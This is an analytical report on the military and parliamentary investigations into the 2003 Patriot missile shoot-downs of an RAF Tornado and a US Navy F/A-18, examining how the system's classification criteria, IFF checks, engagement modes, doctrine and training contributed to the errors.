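# Army and Defense Science Board reviews of Patriot operations after the 2003 friendly-fire shoot-downs

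## How a Patriot battery decides to fire, and who reviewed the 2003 shoot-downs

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army has fielded since the early 1980s. The Army bought it to shoot down aircraft and from 1988 upgraded it to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. The military calls mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces fratricide. Accident boards, an expert panel and a research laboratory then investigated why a highly automated system operated by trained soldiers had fired on friendly aircraft.

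### The battery, the battalion and the people at the consoles

A Patriot battery, which the Army also calls a fire unit, has one radar, one control van and up to eight launchers. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army handbook from 2000, gives a launcher's load as four PAC-2 missiles or sixteen of the newer PAC-3. A PAC-2 explodes close to its target, while a PAC-3 flies straight into it. The radar antenna stays facing one sector of the sky and steers its beam electronically. The same radar searches, tracks, sends identification queries and guides missiles in flight.

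During a fight, the crew runs the unmanned radar from the Engagement Control Station (ECS), a van connected to it by a 38-metre cable. Two soldiers, the tactical control officer and an enlisted tactical control assistant, watch the radar picture there, and a third runs the radios. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army field manual for Patriot crews, assigns one console operator to start and monitor engagements and the other to make sure that the battery does not engage friendly aircraft.

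A battalion controls up to six batteries from its own van, the Information and Coordination Central (ICC), which has no radar. The tactical director and an assistant see the combined tracks of all the batteries. They resolve conflicts when two batteries identify the same object differently, choose the battery best placed to shoot, and order or forbid the shot. A data link and two voice circuits connect the vans. The tactical director and the battery's officer use one voice circuit for identification, and their assistants use the other for engagements.

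An air defense brigade and the Air Force are above the battalion in the chain of command. Higher command decides how freely the batteries may fire and can assign an identity to a track over the data link. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of the Tornado inquiry, in 2003 a US-led air operations center in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defense, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's ground-based air defense. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes more simply in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, which grants the authority to engage.

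### From radar echo to launch

The 1987 manual sets out the firing sequence step by step. The Army wrote it before the missile-defense upgrades and put the numerical values in a classified companion volume. It is a good guide to the order of the steps and the handling of aircraft, but a weaker guide to the software used in 2003.

When something in the radar's sector returns an echo, the computer in the ECS opens a track, the system's record of one object that the radar appears to be following. The computer reports the track to the ICC, where software tries to match it with tracks from other batteries, neighboring battalions and the brigade. A match provides any information the others already have about the object, including its identity. Sometimes a track is false, meaning that no object exists, but it can look to the crew like any other track.

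Classification and identification come next, as separate judgments. Classification means judging whether the tracked object is an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions. The computer does this largely from the way the object flies. Identification means judging whose object it is.

According to the 1987 manual, the computer identifies aircraft using a point score. Every few seconds it adds points for signs that an aircraft is friendly and subtracts points for signs that it is hostile. An aircraft gains points for keeping to a safe-passage corridor and loses points for coming from airspace that planners have marked as hostile. If commanders allow these criteria, it also loses points for jamming or for appearing suddenly at low altitude. The computer uses the total to classify the track as a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile.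 The software has three sets of point values, for peacetime, rising tension and war. Users can switch between the sets but cannot change the values. An operator can also overrule the computer and assign an identity manually.

The strongest single piece of evidence is the reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The battery sends a radio signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. According to the Ministry of Defence, IFF has five modes, which can work alone or in parallel. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Mode 4 is encrypted, and under the 1987 rules a valid Mode 4 reply immediately makes a track a "true friend", regardless of what an operator entered earlier.

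An IFF reply can identify an aircraft as friendly, but the lack of one does not prove it hostile. The aircraft may be an enemy, its transponder may be broken, or the battery may lack the right codes. According to the Ministry, Patriot's software nevertheless included the lack of an IFF reply among the characteristics it used to recognize hostile missiles. A broken transponder could therefore count against a friendly aircraft both in determining what it was and in determining whose it was.

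Whether a battery may engage a track depends on both the track's identity and the weapons control status that higher command sets for the area. Under "weapons free," the system may automatically engage hostile or unknown tracks, and under "weapons tight," only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold," it engages nothing automatically, but an operator can still engage a hostile track by hand. The U.S. Army recommended in the manual that a battery keep most of its sector on hold when protecting friendly aircraft is the priority.

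The computer then ranks the eligible tracks. Each battery has a list of places to defend, with priorities from 1 to 8, and for each threatening track the computer works out

time left to fire = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the missile.

If an aircraft is 60 seconds from an airfield and the missile needs 40 seconds to get there, the crew has 20 seconds to launch. The computer repeats the calculation every second and keeps the tracks in a queue of targets to engage. When the order of the queue changed, the 1987 consoles did not immediately update the list on the screen. Instead, a track number blinked to show that the list was out of date, and the operator pressed a switch to bring up the current one.

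After the decision to engage, the computer picks a launcher and sends one more IFF query. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the shot, and a valid reply in Mode 1 or Mode 3 puts it on hold. If the battery's IFF equipment is not working, the computer skips this check and the launch goes ahead.

The crew can still abort a missile after launch, which Hawley lists among the decisions open to the human operator. The 1987 manual describes one way to do this, a switch that shuts off the radar. Using it destroys every missile the battery has in flight, but the battery then can't search for or track targets until the radar comes back on, even if it is under attack.

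### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. The computer still finds and ranks the targets, and the operator normally works down the queue. In automatic mode, a form of supervisory control, Patriot fires on a qualifying track unless the operator monitoring the system intervenes. The 1987 software had a preset delay of 0 to 30 seconds, which determined how long a target had to stay in the queue before an automatic launch, and so how much time the crew had to prevent the launch.

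Identification is set separately from firing, so a crew can decide whether to fire while the computer identifies targets. The Army preferred automatic identification because it considered it faster and more reliable than manual identification when the criteria were right. An operator in semi-automatic mode may therefore approve a shot at a target that only the software has judged hostile.

The early evidence conflicts on which engagement mode the U.S. Army wanted crews to use. Hawley recalls that when Patriot first reached units in 1984, the guidance was against using automatic mode. The Army's February 1987 manual called automatic the preferred mode because the Army expected future conflicts to be so intense. These accounts may both be right if the Army changed its mind in between. The manual came out a year before the first missile-defense upgrade, so ballistic missiles cannot fully explain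 the official preference for automatic operation.

Ballistic missiles made the case for automation much stronger. Hawley considers intercepting one too complex and too hurried for a person to take part step by step. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* summarizes the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command's own account of the 2003 war, in which it protected US ground forces. By that account, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage a FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi missile. Telling friend from foe is also less of a problem with ballistic missiles. They have no pilot and no transponder, and one falling toward a defended area is very unlikely to be friendly. Once the computer has classified a track as a ballistic missile, the main thing left for a person to question is the classification, and there is little time to do so.

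Anti-radiation missiles raise a different problem because they target the battery's own radar. Switching the radar off removes the signal the missile homes on, but has the drawback described above. The 1987 manual also provides for decoys 400 to 600 meters to one side. In 2003 the rules of engagement also allowed a battery to shoot at an anti-radiation missile in self-defense, since a crew that has to ask for permission may be dead before the answer arrives. The safety of this rule depended on correct classification, because the crew could fire on its own authority when the system labeled a track an anti-radiation missile and received no IFF response from it.

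### Iraq, March and April 2003

Patriot's job in Iraq was missile defense. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. The coalition deployed up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four other nations, and its aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties overhead. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, by the 32nd Command's count. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, and the Board judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. On 22 March (already 23 March in Kuwait), a Patriot missile destroyed Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710, which the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile, and killed its pilot and navigator. On 2 April, Patriot fire brought down a US Navy F/A-18,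 which the system had classified as a ballistic missile, and killed its pilot. The Board counts a third fratricide incident, in which a US aircrew mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

### The reviews

Investigations began within weeks. Boese reported that spring in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, would offer no explanation while the investigations were under way. Five lines of official inquiry followed.

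| Review | Ordered by | Dates | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF Board of Inquiry, on the Tornado | Royal Air Force | 2003 to 2004 | Summary of May 2004 |
| US Army boards and Central Command, on both aircraft | US Army; US Central Command, which ran the war | From 2003 | Army board reports still classified in 2007; short quotations in Hawley's work |
| Army Inspector General | Not known | Under way in 2003 | A press mention and an entry in a list of briefings |
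| Defense Science Board task force | Pentagon's acquisition office | August 2003 to June 2004 | Summary of January 2005; full report classified |
| Army Research Laboratory, "Patriot Vigilance" project | Major General Michael Vane, commander of Fort Bliss | From 2004 | Hawley's report of 2007 and essay of 2017 |

The British and American inquiries into the Tornado ran in parallel and shared evidence. The RAF board had witness statements from US personnel as well as the wreckage and the aircraft's data recorder. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament on 14 May 2004 that the board's summary was in the Commons Library. The Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* describes such summaries as non-technical texts for general readers. This one covers only the UK board, but it names two American counterparts, a "Board of Officers" and a "Safety Board". The RAF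 board recommended that both receive its full report.

The US Army's own findings are harder to obtain. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes several phrases from the board reports and notes that the reports are classified. (MANPRINT is the Army's program for fitting systems to the people who use them.) Hawley's project staff had read board documents, so he is well placed to report their contents. But the phrases he chose also support his own case about training and automation, and readers without the reports cannot tell what else the boards stressed.

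Even less is known about the Army Inspector General's work. In 2003 the Arms Control Association described it as a study of Patriot's performance, separate from Central Command's investigation of the two shoot-downs. Colonel Michael Rhoden briefed the Defense Science Board task force on it at a meeting on 29 and 30 October 2003, so the Inspector General had something to present within seven months of the shoot-downs. Neither source gives any findings. The scope of the work is also uncertain, because the task force's list calls it an "investigation" and the Association calls it a "study".

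At the same October meeting, the task force heard about an Air Force friendly-fire investigation and heard Central Command's views. It later heard from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, and the Center for Naval Analyses. In March 2004, a consultant to the Army's missile-defense program office gave it another assessment of the F/A-18 incident. The Defense Science Board published only a summary of the full report, but Hawley reprints two of the report's unclassified recommendations, both calling for keeping a "man-in-the-loop".

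The Army Research Laboratory's work began in 2004, when Vane wrote to ask how a crew can be alert at the right moment when almost the whole day is boredom and the last minute is panic. He wanted to know how the air defense branch had got into a position where the incidents were close to inevitable, rather than have them dissected again. Hawley's team spent most of that summer and fall reading board documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching Patriot crews train, and briefed Vane in October. Two longer reports, one on supervisory control and one on training, followed in 2006.

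Hawley presents the Defense Science Board's recommendations as reinforcing his own. The two groups reached similar conclusions by different routes, but their evidence overlapped. The task force took briefings from military investigators, and the laboratory worked from the investigation boards' papers. Because both groups took the facts of the shoot-downs largely from earlier investigations, their agreement is better evidence for their diagnosis of problems with automation and training than for those facts.

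## The RAF and US boards on the Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, early on 23 March local time. Its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, had attacked anti-aircraft sites near Baghdad, according to UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004). The RAF board of inquiry spent a year working out why a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for a missile. It found eight contributory factors, most of them involving the Patriot system. US Central Command publicly attributed the shoot-down mainly to one of them, the failure of the Tornado's transponder.

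### The last minutes of the flight

Before the engines started, ground crew checked the aircraft's IFF and found it working. The mission went as planned, and on the way back into Kuwaiti airspace the crew checked that the IFF switches were set correctly. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), Main then began descending from 23,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence puts the aircraft at 17,938 feet when the missile hit at 2:48 a.m. Neither man had begun to eject, and the board concluded from the seats and other equipment that both died instantly.

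The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its battery had successfully engaged one the day before, and the operators had up to 50 tracks to monitor, FlightGlobal (2004) reported. As ZG710 began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and received no reply. The track now met all the conditions for a shot in self-defense, and the crew launched at a range of 25 kilometers, according to FlightGlobal.

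The Ministry did not say whether the battery was in semi-automatic or automatic mode, which matters for judging the crew. Its statement that the crew launched the missile suggests a deliberate act. But Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders looked for a way to let the system remain in automatic mode, which implies that batteries were already using it. If this battery was in automatic mode, the crew may have allowed a launch rather than ordered one.

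The board named the Patriot missile as the immediate cause and listed the contributory factors without ranking them. A reader can weigh each factor by asking whether the battery would still have fired without it.

### Criteria, rules and doctrine

Patriot's programmers had drawn the criteria for anti-radiation missiles from the many types available worldwide. Such a list has an obvious appeal for an army that may have to fight anywhere, since a battery can arrive in a new country and recognize whatever the enemy has bought. The drawback is that the criteria become, in the board's words, "very broad", and a Tornado descending toward the radar fitted them. The board thought that they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. That threat was small. The Times reported that Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the whole war, and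 UPI pointed out that with no Iraqi aircraft flying such an attack was unlikely. (UPI also wrote of "too-taut" rules of engagement, which turns the board's complaint upside down.)

Narrower criteria would probably have saved the aircraft. If the system had not classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the Patriot crew would have had an unidentified track and no authority of their own to shoot at it. Outsiders cannot confirm that a descending Tornado would have fallen outside criteria written for Iraq, because neither the criteria nor the flight characteristics of Iraq's missiles are public. With narrower criteria, a battery might also fail to recognize a missile that intelligence had missed, and the Ministry published no estimate of that risk.

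The board criticized the self-defense rule as not robust enough to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. On the night of the shoot-down, the rule required both the classification and the absence of an IFF reply. These checks were not independent because the missing reply had already counted toward the classification, so the crew learned very little from their query.

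A stronger rule would have required some evidence that did not depend on the transponder, such as confirmation from the battalion that no friendly aircraft was in that part of the sky. Under that rule, this crew could not have fired based only on the symbol and the lack of a transponder reply. It is less clear whether the change would have been worth making, because a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile would also have had to wait for confirmation, and this battery could reach its battalion only through a neighboring unit.

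Doctrine, like the rule, encouraged the crew to fire. The board found that the Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It judged that if this crew had held its fire, the system would probably have reclassified ZG710 as the aircraft's flight path changed.

If the crew had waited, the computer would have dropped the missile label by itself. The software keeps reclassifying a track as it moves, and an aircraft approaching a runway will at some point stop flying like a missile aimed at a radar. The Ministry does not say how long this would have taken. If it was a few seconds, the doctrine of firing early decided the outcome, but if it was most of a minute, waiting would have been hard for a crew who believed the missile was coming for them.

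The role of training is harder to test. The Ministry describes the crew as "fully trained" but adds that their training had concentrated on generic threats, with too little on Iraq's own weapons or on spotting false alarms. Flight International (2004) called the operators "newly trained" and The Times called them inexperienced. All three descriptions could fit soldiers who had finished the course but had little practice, a problem the Army Research Laboratory later found across the branch. Practice with false alarms would have given this crew a reason to doubt the symbol, but not much more information to check it against.

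### A battery without its communications

The battery had reached Kuwait only a month earlier, according to UPI, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew could talk to battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, which had proper voice and data links. They therefore worked autonomously, without the battalion's combined picture of the airspace.

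The board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the crew recognize ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. This is plausible, because the Tornado was returning with other coalition aircraft and keeping to the published speeds and heights for the base. Working links would have improved the Tornado's chances, but somebody would still have had to notice before the launch that the wider picture conflicted with the missile symbol. The board traced the wrong classification to the flight path, the broad criteria and the missing IFF reply. FlightGlobal reported that autonomous operation "resulted in" the error, but the board did not claim this.

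The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, the coalition's shared unencrypted mode. Its Mode 4 equipment worked throughout. The board thought the missing links to the battalion might have made the Mode 1 codes harder to obtain, and it concluded that the lack of codes made the accident more likely. UPI treated the missing codes as being as important as the fault on the Tornado itself, on the grounds that the battery should have picked up the aircraft's Mode 1 signal.

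That argument assumes that the Tornado's transponder could reply. The board thought the most likely explanation for its silence was a failed power supply, and a transponder without power cannot answer in any mode. The codes would have mattered only if the fault had disabled Mode 4 and left Mode 1 working. The Ministry does not rule this out, but it reports no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any IFF query during the mission, which fits a complete failure better. The missing codes may have made no difference to ZG710, but they were a serious gap in the battery's safeguards against mistakes and would have endangered an aircraft whose Mode 4 alone had failed.

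### The transponder and the route home

The board reached its finding on the transponder largely by elimination. The ground check had covered only Mode 4, as procedure required, and the transponder had passed. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier missiles, which regularly tested the IFF of departing aircraft, logged no fault. After take-off, however, radar units following the strike did not see the IFF work again, according to UPI. The board ruled out external damage and the possibility that the navigator had switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose. Investigators then found that certain power failures might not show up in the cockpit. The Times reported that a warning light should have come on, but the loss of power disabled that too.

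The board's firmest finding was that a Mode 4 reply from ZG710's transponder would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The Defense Science Board task force later found that Mode 4 had wider problems than the fault on one aircraft.

The coalition had procedures for aircraft that lost their IFF, but a crew could use them only if they knew it had failed, and Main and Williams did not know. This weakens another of the eight factors, the board's finding that instructions on flying without IFF were misleading. Clearer instructions would have helped a crew who knew about the failure, but probably not this crew, unless the instructions had also required a check in flight.

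Changing the return route might have done more to prevent the shoot-down. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or the likely arcs of their missiles. If they had, the board wrote, ZG710 "might have taken a different route". The track alarmed the crew because it was descending toward their radar, as an anti-radiation missile would. A route that kept returning aircraft from doing this could have removed the resemblance. The board attributed the problem to a breakdown in planning and communication. Such a breakdown was more likely because separate commands controlled the airspace and the Army's batteries.

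### Central Command's finding

Central Command announced its conclusions on 14 May 2004, the day the Ministry published its summary. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported officials as saying that the aircraft's transponder had failed, which led Patriot to misidentify it. The investigators determined that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. They found no negligence, and the military did not charge or discipline anyone.

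The RAF board agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but it faulted the rules themselves. A finding of no negligence means that the soldiers did what the Army required of them. It does not show whether the Army required the right things. Five of the RAF's eight factors concern Patriot: the criteria, the self-defense rule, doctrine and training, autonomous operation and IFF procedures. Central Command attributed the shoot-down to the broken transponder and took the rest of the system as given. A working transponder would have prevented the shot, but Central Command did not explain why an aircraft that failed to answer looked like a missile.

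British ministers also gave the transponder a prominent place. Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed three contributory factors: the Tornado's IFF, the wide classification criteria and the rules of engagement. He did not mention the missing communications, the Mode 1 codes, the training or the route. The disagreement is less apparent from the two governments' short statements than from the board's full list.

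The American boards were also more critical than Central Command's announcement. Hawley writes that board reports faulted Patriot training for "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". He also quotes, without naming the source, a description of Patriot's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". This is almost the RAF's wording, and it may also come from a board report. Because the British and American investigators shared their evidence, they may have used the same finding rather than reached it separately. The boards may therefore have differed less than the six-page British summary and the American press release do.

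### One minute or ten seconds

The RAF board found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. Hawley put the decision time at less than ten seconds in his 2007 report for the Army Research Laboratory. The difference matters for several of the tests above. A crew with ten seconds can read the symbol and act on it, but a minute would also let them query the track again, call the neighboring battery and perhaps watch the flight path change.

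Press reports add little to the RAF's side of the argument. FlightGlobal's "less than 1min" and The Times' 60 seconds both come from coverage of the British findings. The Times also described the Tornado as 16 miles and one minute's flying time from the battery, which implies a speed of 960 miles an hour. That is well above the speed of sound and implausible for an aircraft coming in to land. The minute more likely refers to how long the crew had to decide than to the Tornado's flying time.

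Hawley's figure also has weaknesses. He cites no source for it, though his staff had read board documents and it may have come from those. It appears in a sentence about how little time Patriot crews have against ballistic missiles, but the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

Both figures may be right if they measure different things. The RAF's minute is the time available. Ten seconds could be the time the crew took, or the time remaining at a later step in the engagement. If the crew had a minute and used ten seconds, the board's criticism of the "engage early" doctrine becomes stronger, because the crew had time to wait and had learned not to. Neither Hawley nor the Ministry explains how the figure was reached. For the time available, the RAF's minute deserves more weight, because the board was investigating this engagement and had witness statements from both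 countries, while Hawley mentions the time in passing.

### What Britain changed

The board made 12 recommendations, of which the Ministry published five. The first two were for more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and for closer coordination between the organizations that plan airspace and those that use it. The others dealt with passing on the findings, and included a request that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did. The RAF could not change Patriot's software or the US Army's training, so it could do little more than follow up on the factors it had criticized most.

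The head of RAF Strike Command accepted the recommendations and added three. He wanted every aircraft to exchange an IFF query and reply with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that the cockpit warning came on for every type of IFF failure, and he asked for a review of doctrine to improve liaison and airspace coordination in the air operations center. On ZG710, a check in the air could have revealed a fault that the ground check had missed, and a reliable warning would have let the crew use the procedures for a lost IFF. The Ministry said in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

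Britain also planned to fit its Tornados with a new system called Successor IFF. The program predated the shoot-down, although FlightGlobal presented it as a response. In a letter printed in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, the chief of defence procurement, Robert Walmsley, described plans to fit the system to some 40 types of ship, vehicle and aircraft. The only fitting contract at that point was for the Tornado F3 fighter. FlightGlobal reported that the RAF would refit all its GR4s by mid-2007, with the first 40 due in 2004. UPI reported that 27 F3s would also be refitted in 2004.

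The loss of ZG710 may have given the GR4 higher priority, but this is uncertain. In May 2003, long before the board reported, the defence minister Lord Bach said that installation in the GR4 was planned "by early 2004" (Hansard, 2003). By April 2004 the government expected to equip nearly half of more than 1,000 platforms over the next two financial years and the rest by the end of the decade (Hansard, 2004). This timetable was slower than Lord Bach's if he meant the whole fleet, but consistent with it if he meant the first aircraft.

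It is unclear whether the GR4 refit finished on time. The 2007 *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* credited the Ministry with some improvements in identifying friendly forces in air and naval operations. It also found that over half of the equipment programs in this field had run late, been postponed or been cut back in the previous four years, but its conclusions do not mention the Tornado.

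### What an accident board can establish

The RAF board did best where it had physical evidence and records. It determined the aircraft's height from the data recorder, established from the seats that nobody had tried to eject, and identified which IFF codes the battery had loaded. The investigation took 12 months against a target of 14 weeks. The Public Accounts Committee attributes the delay to the board's wait for a study of the Tornado's IFF by QinetiQ, a British defence research company, and to its difficulty getting American technical data in a format that British systems could use. The Ministry nevertheless praised the US Army's cooperation as excellent, so the problem may have been the format of the files rather than any unwillingness to share them.

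The power failure is a less certain finding because the board inferred it after excluding other explanations. The board's statements about what would have happened otherwise are even less certain. Its statement that a delay would "probably" have led to reclassification was an expert judgment. Simulations of the same descent, with narrower criteria or a later launch, could have tested that judgment, but the Ministry's summary mentions none.

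A single accident also cannot show how often Patriot would classify a friendly aircraft as a missile. Flight International quoted the Ministry as describing "unique circumstances", while a senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria". Both statements can be true. If a Mode 4 reply was enough to prevent the missile classification, any number of aircraft could have flown a similar path past a Patriot radar without anyone noticing how broad the criteria were. To count them, investigators would have needed the tracks of aircraft that returned safely, but an accident board starts from the aircraft that was lost.

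## The US investigations of the F/A-18

On 24 March 2003, the day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf locked its radar on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News reported, and the jet returned safely. Nine days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between the two incidents, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, this precaution was one reason an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

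### The F-16 and the standby procedure

The F-16 pilot thought the radar belonged to an enemy missile system. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who was with the battery, told 60 Minutes that the people on the ground were also mistaken and thought they were under Iraqi mortar fire (CBS News, *The Patriot Flawed?*). *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports, without citing a source, that the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover, and that it mistook the F-16 for an enemy. If so, nobody was at the consoles to stop a launch, and the pilot's shot may have prevented one.

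Lock-ons were common enough to change how pilots flew. An article on the website Trench Art, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes crews dropping chaff, maneuvering hard and calling radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. The Air Force maintained that the F-16 pilot had not known the radar was American. Another F-16 pilot was unapologetic, saying there was now one fewer radar to target them. These accounts show that friendly crews other than the Tornado's had reason to fear Patriot, but they cannot show how many aircraft came close to being shot down, because a lock-on is not a decision to fire.

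Central Command called the Tornado and F-16 incidents "separate and distinct" but was considering procedural changes, according to FlightGlobal. Hawley describes one change that followed the Tornado incident. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby. The computer could still find, classify and rank targets at full speed, but someone had to return a launcher to ready before it could fire. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before the system engaged. He does not say who gave the order or whether the F-16 incident contributed to it.

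### Central Command's account of 2 April

By 14 April 2003, Central Command had said that a Patriot missile probably hit White's aircraft, as CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported. It did not publish its findings until 10 December 2004, when it posted a summary on its website after informing White's family. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings. His spokeswoman, Captain Kelly Frushour, did not know its outcome, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004), a statement released the same day as the summary, concentrates on the nine Iraqi missiles Patriot destroyed and refers readers to Central Command for the friendly-fire investigations.

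White and a wingman in another F/A-18 were near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Central Command's account, a Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the ICC, which designated its flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front line detected the aircraft and also judged it to be a missile, heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* identifies those troops as the Army's 3rd Infantry Division.

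The reports reinforced one another, and operators at both batteries and at the ICC became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to a passage quoted in The Washington Post. The Post then reports that the ICC ordered the launch of two missiles. In the passage quoted by NBC News, the ICC "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and two missiles left their launchers. An order to change a battery's status is different from an order to fire, and the Post's paraphrase omits this distinction. Central Command added that somebody had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not explain how.

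Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, had published a fuller version ten months earlier, based on unnamed Army sources. He identifies the forward unit as Echo Battery of the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, with which he had traveled before the shoot-down. The radar that the F-16 hit may therefore have been Echo's, though Riggs does not say so. During the weeks in Kuwait, the battalion's crews had seen many false missile tracks. The track on their screens on 2 April was more convincing because its symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it, and the computer had calculated a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position. The ICC also confirmed the track.

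### Why the batteries' agreement proved so little

Agreement between the two batteries was weak evidence that White's aircraft was a missile, because they used the same kind of radar, the same classification software and the same criteria. Whatever led one computer to label the aircraft a missile was likely to have the same effect on the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a shared fault weakens a second battery's confirmation. Suppose that after one battery reports a missile, the odds are still 10 to 1 that the report is wrong, and that a second battery would recognize a real missile 90 percent of the time. If the second battery's mistakes are independent and it would mislabel an aircraft only 1 percent of the time, its agreement multiplies the odds of a real missile by 90 (0.90 ÷ 0.01). The probability of a real missile rises from about 9 percent to 90 percent. But if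 the batteries share a fault, so that the second would repeat the first's mistake 80 percent of the time, its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.1 (0.90 ÷ 0.80). The probability then rises to only about 10 percent, although the operators see the same two reports as in the first case.

The ICC added even less, because it has no radar and relied on what the batteries sent it to designate a missile track. The data link passes on information about matched tracks, so the forward crew may have seen a missile label that came from the other battery. Central Command wrote that the forward battery also made the mistaken judgment, but the published quotations do not show whether its computer classified the object before or after receiving the ICC's designation. If the label came over the link, the three sets of screens all displayed a single judgment.

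A second radar may even have contributed to the error. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol describes how two similar radars following one aircraft could produce a false missile track.

The RAF board that investigated the Tornado shoot-down thought that the battalion's wider picture would probably have helped an isolated battery recognize a friendly aircraft. The forward battery had that connection on 2 April, but the connection spread a mistake instead of correcting it. The battery that shot down the Tornado might still have benefited from a link to its battalion, but mainly if the link had carried evidence from outside the Patriot system, such as the air operations center's knowledge of where friendly aircraft were flying.

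Such evidence protected aircraft only while Patriot classified them as aircraft. Captain Ben Martinez, who commanded a Patriot battery, told FlightGlobal that a battery could not engage an unknown aircraft in a safe corridor even if the aircraft's IFF had failed. He expected airborne radar or the air operations center to identify it. A ballistic missile label removed this protection and may also have prevented an IFF check. According to a May 2003 press report reprinted in *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), a memorial page, Patriot was not designed to look for an IFF signal from an object it had identified as a missile. The battery that shot down the Tornado did query what it took for an anti-radiation missile, so the report can be right only if Patriot treated ballistic missiles differently or the battery sent the query before the target was classified as a missile.

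Crews could press a tab on the console to see a track's detailed data, including its speed, which could distinguish a missile from a much slower aircraft. Riggs's sources told him that the missiles had left before Echo's crew could check. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery then came close to shooting down White's wingman, whose symbol had changed from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they were farther from the supposed threat, took time to examine the data, and held their fire. This account comes from unnamed sources who had an interest in showing that soldiers could judge better than the machine. If the story is accurate, checking a track's speed was a better safeguard than relying on matching symbols, which had not protected White.

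### How an order to prepare fired the missiles

Hawley's 2017 essay describes what happened between "launch status" and the launch. The system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the ICC ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so when launchers returned to ready, the first one available fired.

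The result depended on the engagement mode, which controlled whether the system needed an operator's permission to fire, and the launcher status, which controlled whether it could fire.

| Engagement mode | Launcher status | Result when a ballistic missile track qualifies for engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Semi-automatic | Ready | No launch until an operator authorizes it |
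| Automatic | Standby | No launch |
| Automatic | Ready | Launch, unless an operator stops it |

The tactical director gave an order that would have been safe in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, only standby status prevented the missiles from launching, and the order ended it. Hawley writes that the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

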